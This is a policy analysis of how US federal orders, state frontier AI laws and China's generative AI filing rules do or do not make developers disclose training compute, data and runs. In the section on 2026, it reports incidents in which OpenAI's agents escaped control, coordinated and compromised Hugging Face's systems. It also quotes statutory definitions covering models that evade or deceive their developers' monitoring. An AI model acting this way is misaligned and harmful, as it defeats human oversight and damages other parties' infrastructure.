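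Because the reports were confidential, outsiders also could not check whether the scheme worked. That may be acceptable when the aim is to give officials early warning. Publishing a few totals, such as the number of reported runs and how many companies had run each type of test, would have reduced the problem without exposing any one company, although with so few companies even totals could be revealing.

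Almost no models exceeded the threshold when BIS proposed it. That made sense for a rule about future models, but it meant BIS would have had little experience with reports before their number rose. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, which suggests that BIS's workload would have grown quickly. BIS planned to update the limits as technology changed, which could have kept the number of reporting companies small. But each increase would have exempted models as capable as those the rule was first meant to cover.

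### What the government had collected by January 2025

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that the Commerce Department had received initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by the time it proposed the rule. The federal government had therefore already obtained some information about training by legally requiring companies to provide it. Because the answers are confidential, the public cannot tell how detailed or useful they were.

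BIS could survey only companies it had already identified, so it could miss a developer that had kept its plans quiet. The rule would have required such a developer to report to BIS without being asked. It would also have given officials quarterly reports to compare over time, instead of a single set of answers.

A November 2024 copy of AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed, not final. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump then revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on his first day in office. The revocation removed the instruction behind the proposal, and the rule was never made final.

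The government gave up regular reporting just as companies began to cross the threshold, so there was little chance to see whether the scheme would work. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have clearly passed 10^26 operations. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to revive the reporting duty without a new law, though a company could challenge that use of the act in court.

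### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. By then concern had shifted to models that could find and exploit software flaws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities.

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose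 "trusted partners", who will receive it early and are meant to use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to the other trusted partners. If the public release comes later, officials may have had the model for more than a month by then. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days, and describes the final version as more favourable to industry.

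The order includes no request for information about training, such as how much compute a developer used, what data it chose, where its chips are or when its next run will begin. A developer can choose whether to involve the government while a model is still under development. Access to a model also reveals little about how the developer made it. An official can measure whether the model breaks into a test network without learning whether that ability came from a larger main run, a new form of reinforcement learning or another company's model.

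For example, suppose a developer finishes its main run in June, completes post-training in September and plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 November. Under the new framework, a 30-day period of government access would begin on 2 October. Under the 2024 proposal, BIS should have known about the run before it started. If the developer used the model only for its own research, the new framework's access period would never begin.

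Unlike a compute threshold, an NSA test could identify a dangerous model that a developer built efficiently, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Testing also avoids flagging a large model that turns out to be harmless. But the order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model could help with biological weapons and still fall outside the category. A better system would use reports of training runs to decide which models to test early, and use the tests to decide which ones need further action.

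Trump's order resembles the 2023 order he had abolished in that the government again wants to see powerful models early, but it does not bring back compulsory reports on training, the earlier order's most distinctive feature. Some critics thought it was a return to the earlier policy. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of it "a rehash" of the 2023 order, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. The Congressional Research Service also finds some of the two orders' tasks similar.

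It is also unclear how freely companies can refuse. According to the Center for American Progress, in the same month as the order, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Developers that saw this happen have a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary programme. Such pressure may get officials access to a model, but it does not give them regular or comparable information about training. Because the finished framework is unpublished, outsiders also cannot see whether officials ask for more than the order describes.

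### The September 2026 order and accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The order also gives them the abbreviation "SI", according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It adds nothing to what developers must disclose. The same day, Trump asked Congress to put the term into law, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Congress did so, it would need to make clear that existing laws about artificial intelligence still applied to the same systems.

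The other was a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its main commitments, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), are that each company will set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent outside auditor who assesses whether they function, and create a board committee to consider internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. According to the document, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

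None of these commitments requires a company to disclose its compute, training data or planned runs. The auditors report to the company's own directors, who may learn much more about training than the public does. How much the auditors learn depends on what the company's controls cover. An auditor would have to look at training records to check a limit on the size of a run or a rule for protecting weights during training, but might never see those records if the controls cover only products already on sale.

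Unlike the 2024 BIS proposal, the accord includes a routine check by someone outside the company. However, it does not specify the information to be checked, whereas the proposal specified what companies would report. In principle, it would be simple to combine the two by having an auditor examine a compute report before the company sent it to a regulator. This would require a common counting method, a protected right for the auditor to see the records, and a penalty for misleading answers.

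Outside experts disagreed about whether self-regulation would be enough. Rugaber and colleagues quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned "so much faith in self-policing" after recent hacking incidents. His colleague Shri Narayanan viewed the accord more favorably, as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures, which limits how much new information the accord is likely to produce.

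### Proposals in Congress and the future of state laws

Congress could give a federal agency the lasting authority that Order 14110 lacked. The three main proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare would each place a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how early and how closely the regulator would likely see training.

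The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect would depend largely on what the regulator could ask for and how it used its evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would then be in a strong position to request training records, because they could withhold approval. But they might request the records only after training, when the main decision left would be whether to allow the release.

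The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could notice a change of plan or an undisclosed run more easily than an outside office could, provided they could see computing schedules as well as finished models. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit would require measurements during development and probably records of post-training. Most of the draft's measures would begin only after 18 months.

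A bill that Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford proposed in September 2026 would instead rely on the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure. The commission usually acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it is well placed to pursue a company for a false public statement. It would need new expertise to judge whether a report about a training run was technically plausible. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation addressed a narrower subject, the use of AI to build AI, which rules that apply only from public release can miss.

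Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, matters as much as the content of these bills. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, so a federal report would be a minimum. The administration has pursued a more uniform system. A December 2025 executive order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directs the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws. A March 2026 policy framework also recommends that Congress take a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

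There is a reasonable case for one national standard, because a company that trains one model should not have to calculate its compute in several ways for several states. A federal agency can also collect sensitive information that a small state office may struggle to protect. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, and the Federal Communications Commission's authority over AI models is open to doubt, since Congress created it to regulate communications. If a weak federal standard did override the state laws before Congress passed a stronger one, the country could lose its only binding duties on developers that currently depend on training compute.

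## What the state frontier laws make developers publish and report

The three state frontier laws are California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it. All three use training compute to define which developers they cover, but none requires a developer to state how much it used. They deal mostly with risk, covering how a company looks for dangerous abilities in its models, what it finds, and what goes wrong.

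### Who has which duties in California

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on a "large frontier developer". A developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
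| Transparency report for each new model | Seven basic facts | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments |
| Risk from internal use of models | No duty | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Also banned if they concern the framework |
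| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The revenue test depends on sales, not spending. A start-up that raised $5 billion, spent most of it on chips and took in $50 million in revenue would not count as large, however powerful its model was.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report or hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it, so the attorney general would have to use another law. Even for a large developer, the maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

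### The safety framework

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user.

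The framework must cover ten subjects. Four concern testing and precautions: how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all this before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. Four concern organisation: which standards the company follows, how it makes sure staff apply the framework, how it handles incidents, and when it updates the document. The last two are the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

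The act sets no minimum for any of these. It requires a company to keep its own promises, which gives the company a reason to promise little. A company that commits to six weeks of outside testing before each release risks a fine if it allows only four, while a commitment to outside testing "where appropriate" is almost impossible to violate. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public at least learns the date of the change and the company's reason for it.

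A framework has to discuss the training process only as it relates to the security of model weights. A company could choose to say more, for example by committing to test a model each time its training compute doubled, and the act would then bind it to that commitment. But a framework that relied only on tests of finished models would also comply.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report, which a smaller frontier developer could fit on half a page, has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions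 on use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. The summaries may not show which tests the company ran or how well it ran them. A company that used no outside evaluators can simply say so. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists the model's capabilities among the report's contents, but AGORA's text contains no such item. Large developers will describe some capabilities in their risk assessment summaries, but smaller developers do not have to.

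The developer also has some control over how often it reports, because its framework must explain how it decides that a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Suppose a company releases a model, then spends six months improving it with reinforcement learning and puts out a new version every few weeks. It would publish several reports if it defined "substantial" broadly, but perhaps none until the next model if it defined the word narrowly. The definition matters more as more of a model's ability comes from post-training.

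Developers can meet the duty with a model card or system card, which many of them already published with new models, so the cost of complying is low. But the law may require only a few lines of a long, detailed card, and the company can leave the rest out of its next one.

### What the state receives in confidence

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do so every three months, unless they give the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. These summaries are the state's earliest regular source of information on unreleased models. But they concern the risk of using a model the company already has, and need not describe how the company trained it or what it plans to train next.

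Incident reports go to the same office. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour.

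A report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved. The theft of a leading model's weights would not meet the first of these definitions if nobody was hurt. This is a serious gap for compute-based oversight, because the thieves would have the product of a very large training run without needing the chips.

The public cannot request internal-use summaries or incident reports under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised incident totals.

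**Redactions.** Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express right to see that version. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

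### What SB 53 leaves out

The act mentions the amount of computing used in training only in its definitions. A developer must work out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and it never has to report the figure or the calculation. Nor does AGORA's text require developers to disclose:

- the number, type, owner or location of the chips;
- the dates on which training began and ended, or any planned run;
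- the sources, size or content of the training data, which a separate California law, AB 2013, partly covers;
- the number of weights, the architecture or the methods of post-training;
- the cost of training or the energy it used.

The law can apply from the start of a training run, but a developer does not have to tell the state that the run has begun. The only date in a transparency report is the release date.

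A transparency report is only weak evidence that a model is above the threshold, because companies also publish model cards for smaller models and need not say which ones the law required. An official could not compile a reliable list of models above 10^26 FLOP from these documents. A company could also comply with SB 53 without publishing any of the kinds of figures that make it possible to check DeepSeek-V3's compute.

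There are decent reasons for leaving some of this out. The legislature wanted to reduce catastrophic risk, and a compute total alone does not show whether a company tests its models properly. Publishing the total would also help competitors. But concern about competitors does not explain why the state receives no figure at all, since large developers already send it confidential summaries that could include training compute in one line.

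SB 53's one provision about hardware sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to analyze the state's existing cloud infrastructure by 1 January 2027. The provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The analysis would describe the infrastructure available in California but would not show who was using it to train which models.

### New York and Illinois

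Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) replaces the June 2025 version. It copies California's compute threshold and counting rule, and drops the earlier cost tests and the separate rule for distilled models.

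Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The fullest text is the engrossed bill, a version from before the final one (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Law firms' summaries of the signed act agree with it on the main duties and dates, though smaller details may have changed.

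| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations, including post-training | Same | Same in the engrossed bill |
| Test for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same in the engrossed bill |
| Published documents | Framework, transparency reports | Same | Same, plus a redacted annual audit report |
| Confidential documents | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Same | Same |
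| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Required |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours in the engrossed bill |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
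| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Compute totals, chips, run dates, training data | Not required | Not required, but the office can add reporting duties | Not required in the engrossed bill |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The first description fits training information better, since all three laws identify frontier models in the same way and leave the same facts out of their disclosure requirements. The laws differ on deadlines, regulators and audits.

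**New York's disclosure statement.** From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement with the new office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP have to file, so this will be an official list of firms that accept they are above that threshold. It will not name their models, and it will leave out developers below the revenue limit. The penalty for not filing is small, at $1,000 a day plus any fees the company owes.

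Unlike its California counterpart, New York's office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text gives examples, including information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office, but the list is not exhaustive. The office could plausibly use this power to require a confidential compute total for each frontier model without waiting for the legislature. A developer would find it hard to argue that this figure has too little to do with safety, because the law itself uses compute to identify the models of concern.

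New York is also stricter in smaller ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let small state offices see what developers had told New York, but it would also give more people access to sensitive files.

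From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. No other state requires this. The engrossed bill bars financial ties between developer and auditor other than payment for the audit, which cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents and whatever else they reasonably need, though the developer may require them to read the material on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can request the report, but under the bill's wording they also receive it with redactions.

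The audit makes it harder for a company to publish a good framework and ignore it, but does less about a weak framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check each company against its own standards. If a framework does not mention training compute, the auditor has no obvious reason to examine the company's training compute.

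### The first year

Only California's law was in effect during 2026, and its first official figures are not due until 2027. The law's main test that year was a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A lawyer in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes hundreds of agents coordinating, getting past security controls and compromising another company's infrastructure.

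It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report this. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, says it is uncertain whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports. The office is promoting a bill to change the law, so it has an interest in finding a gap, but the law's definitions support its doubt about the threshold. The accounts mention no deaths or injuries, which rules out the categories for loss of control and stolen weights, and no damage near $1 billion. The remaining category is deception of the developer. Agents that break into another company's systems have not necessarily deceived their own developer, and OpenAI could also argue that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

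New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. New York, California and the engrossed Illinois bill all define a critical safety incident the same way. Any deadline matters only once a company decides that an event qualifies, and there may be nobody outside it who knows enough to question that decision.

California also ended the year with no official record of which models had passed 10^26 FLOP or when their developers trained them. The Department of Technology's recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. Without such a record, the department will have to rely on outside estimates and whatever information companies choose to provide.

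### A sound beginning or too weak a law

The case for starting with transparency is that legislators do not yet know which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, so that legislators can base later rules on it. John Bailey, who defends mandated transparency in his AEI study, adds that it holds developers to their safety commitments.

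This argument is strong. The leading companies had published frameworks before the law, but they could abandon them without penalty. SB 53 made those promises enforceable with little added burden and without writing any particular test into law. Similar laws have also spread quickly, which is some evidence that legislators elsewhere find the approach workable. CSIS, comparing state bills with rules abroad, notes that governments still disagree on definitions and scope even where a broad consensus is forming, and that such details have often held up legislation. Agreement among three large states on the same threshold is therefore an achievement.

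Critics think California gave up too much to pass its law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The remaining provisions rely heavily on the company, which writes the standard, judges its own compliance, decides which modifications need a new report and makes the first judgement on whether an incident counts.

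*Trust but Verify* does not really dispute this. Its contributors call SB 53 a critical first step, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluations, make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. They take this position even though some of them have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services, and so might be expected to defend the existing arrangement. The two sides differ mainly over how soon the next step should come.

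On training, the critics have the stronger argument. The case for a transparency law is that it produces evidence for later rules, and SB 53 produces almost no evidence about compute, even though its coverage depends on compute. The law has done more to make safety practices visible, but the incidents of 2026 showed that the state can still miss clearly important events.

### AB 1 and embedded evaluators

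On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. The bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). It is at the first stage of the legislative process, and its terms may change.

| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
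|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment | As the company's framework provides | Before internal use and before release |
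| Outside oversight | None required | Evaluators inside large developers, assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to disclose information or suspend training, use or release |

The bill's lower threshold, as summarized in *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would cover many more models, judging by Epoch AI's count. Models close to the new threshold would become the difficult cases. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls just short of it, but the model would probably cross it if California still counted post-training. Enforcing the law against a company in China would be a separate problem.

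The spending test closes the gap for companies that train large models before they earn much. But someone has to decide which spending on salaries, chips and experiments counts as frontier research, and a company spending close to $100 million would have an incentive to label some of that work as product development.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says AB 1 would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. The wider definition probably matters more than the faster deadlines, since a 24-hour limit doesn't apply to an event outside the definition. The bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, which would cover research that a company does entirely in-house.

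An embedded evaluator, like those in the federal SAFE AI Act draft, could tell the state more about training than an auditor who visits once a year and sees the records the company has kept. If the company had to open its computing schedules and training logs, the evaluator could follow training as it happened, including a growing share of chips going to reinforcement learning. Lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and where the job can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The few people with the right skills may also have worked for the companies they would be watching, or hope to work for them.

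The Office of Emergency Services could use its emergency powers to order a developer to suspend training, as Newsweek reports. But SB 53 does not require developers to tell the office when a run starts. An embedded evaluator might notify the office of a run at a large developer, but it might learn of one at a smaller developer only from an incident report or an employee. Advance notice of large runs, as BIS proposed in 2024, would make the power to suspend training much easier to use.

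California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor the bill, and Mowshowitz reports that the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. Mowshowitz also supports it, expecting its technical problems to be fixed, and says it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been. He lists employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have spoken in its favour, though their employers had not necessarily done so. A federal draft that would override state rules on model development for three years could block parts of it. A companion bill, SB 27, would for the first time make developers publish how they divide their computing power.

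## What China's filing system makes developers hand over

A developer must file a generative AI service with the CAC if it offers the service to the public in mainland China and the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This applies whether the underlying model took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train, whereas American state laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. The filing deals mainly with the model's training data and outputs.

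### What triggers a filing

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA English translation, 2023) have been in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the mainland public. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 17 limits the filing duty to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The measures do not define this phrase, but a chatbot open to anyone plainly fits it and a bank's tool for sorting its own contracts does not.

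A company could therefore train the largest model in China, use it for a year to automate its own research, and file nothing under these measures. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. The Chinese measures also don't cover a Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers. They seem not to cover one that only publishes open weights, because they regulate services, but a company that built a public chatbot on those weights would have to file it. If a service provided to China from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

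Although the duties are triggered late, some of them cover training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information and improve the quality of their data. Article 8 requires clear rules for annotation, the labelling of examples for a model to learn from. A company can hardly reconstruct records of this work afterwards, so it has to keep them during training if it hopes to launch.

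### Two filings and a registration

The older procedure is algorithm filing, which began in March 2022 under rules for recommendation algorithms. DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), shows that the rules cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms as well as personalised feeds and search rankings. Within ten working days of starting a service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to publish. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number or explain what is missing. They must accept a complete file, so this procedure checks the paperwork more than the algorithm.

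The generative AI filing is separate and more demanding. Article 17 of the 2023 measures mentions only a security assessment and the algorithm filing, but *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a Guangzhou city government guide, describes a separate filing for large models and cites Article 17 as its basis.

Suppose a Guangzhou company has trained a text chatbot. For the algorithm filing, it prepares four documents: a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. For the model filing, it assesses the chatbot's training data and answers, then gives the results to the provincial cyberspace office. That office forwards the file to the CAC, which publishes a filing number if it accepts the service. If the company later changes anything in its algorithm filing, it has ten working days to report the change.

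A second company builds a travel app that sends users' questions to the chatbot's model. This company registers the app with the local cyberspace office and does not need its own filing. It has not trained a model, so it has no training corpus to assess. Registration is only for applications that call a filed model directly, so a company that retrained the model on its own data would presumably have to file.

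### Records of where the data came from

The most detailed public guide to the assessment is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so ignoring it is risky for a company. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, along with state bodies and universities.

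The standard treats a website's domain, a data supplier or an open dataset as a source. The evidence a company needs depends on the kind of source:

- For open datasets, it must comply with the licence or hold an authorisation.
- For data it collects itself, it must keep collection records and respect any notice that forbids collection, including the instructions websites give to automated crawlers.
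- For purchased data, it needs a valid contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting material that it has reviewed.
- For its users' own inputs, it should have records of their authorisation.

It must also draw on several sources for each language and each type of data. It must combine foreign material with a "reasonable" amount from mainland China, though the standard gives no ratio.

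A companion standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (GB/T 45652-2025, 2025), covers record-keeping in more detail. Companies should record the web address of each online source, or the name and owner of each outside dataset. They should attach this information to individual samples, and keep training batches separate and labeled so that the contents remain traceable. If another AI service generated some of the fine-tuning data, companies should record the provider, version and date.

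One of its rules is hard to apply. Each source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type, such as images or text in one language. If every website counts as a source, a company could use at most 100 websites for all its Chinese text, which would rule out any large collection of web pages. Companies presumably count a whole crawl or dataset as one source. If so, the rule reveals much less about what each source contains.

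### What the corpus may contain

The 2025 standard lists 31 types of safety risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The standard calls these 29 risks "illegal and unhealthy information". The other two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine, apply only to output.

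A company samples every source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is unlawful or unhealthy, the company may not use that source. It then filters all the data that is left and tests the result. An appendix to the standard gives the sample sizes and pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
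| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a separate bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

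Suppose the Guangzhou company samples 1,000 pages from each of two online forums it is considering, and finds unlawful content on 62 pages of the first and 18 of the second. It must leave out the first forum, at 6.2%, but may use the second, at 1.8%. After collecting from many such sources and filtering the results, it has a corpus of 10 billion documents.

Reviewers now read 4,000 documents chosen at random, and the corpus passes if no more than 160 are bad. This sample can test even a large corpus well, because the accuracy of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many documents are sampled, not on the size of the corpus. If 3% of the corpus is bad, reviewers will find about 120 bad documents and the corpus will almost certainly pass. If 5% is bad, they will find about 200, and the corpus has about a one in 500 chance of passing.

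The software check covers at least a billion documents, and the corpus passes if the software flags no more than 20 million of them. A corpus that is 3% bad would fail if the software detected every bad document, but would pass if it missed half. The company could then train on about 300 million bad documents and still meet both pass marks.

The company also runs these checks itself, so the result is only reliable if the company samples honestly. If 4.5% of a corpus is bad, a single sample of 4,000 would pass about one time in fifteen. A company that drew ten samples and reported only the best would have an even chance of passing. An official could prevent this by choosing the sample or by requiring the company to fix its selection method in advance, but the standard's test methods don't provide for either.

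### Annotation and test questions

The standard separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which teaches it to avoid harmful answers. Each type needs its own written rules on aims, formats, methods and quality. The company must train and examine its annotators, and the person who labels an item may not also review it. Reviewers sample each batch of functional data, send it back if it is inaccurate, and discard it if they find unlawful content. At least one reviewer must approve every item of safety data.

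The company then tests the model's answers. Its bank of at least 2,000 questions must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The bank should also cover every language and type of output the service offers, and the company should update it at least once a month. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot reach it by filtering the answers.

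Because the pass mark applies to the average across all subjects, a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 terrorism questions. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this.

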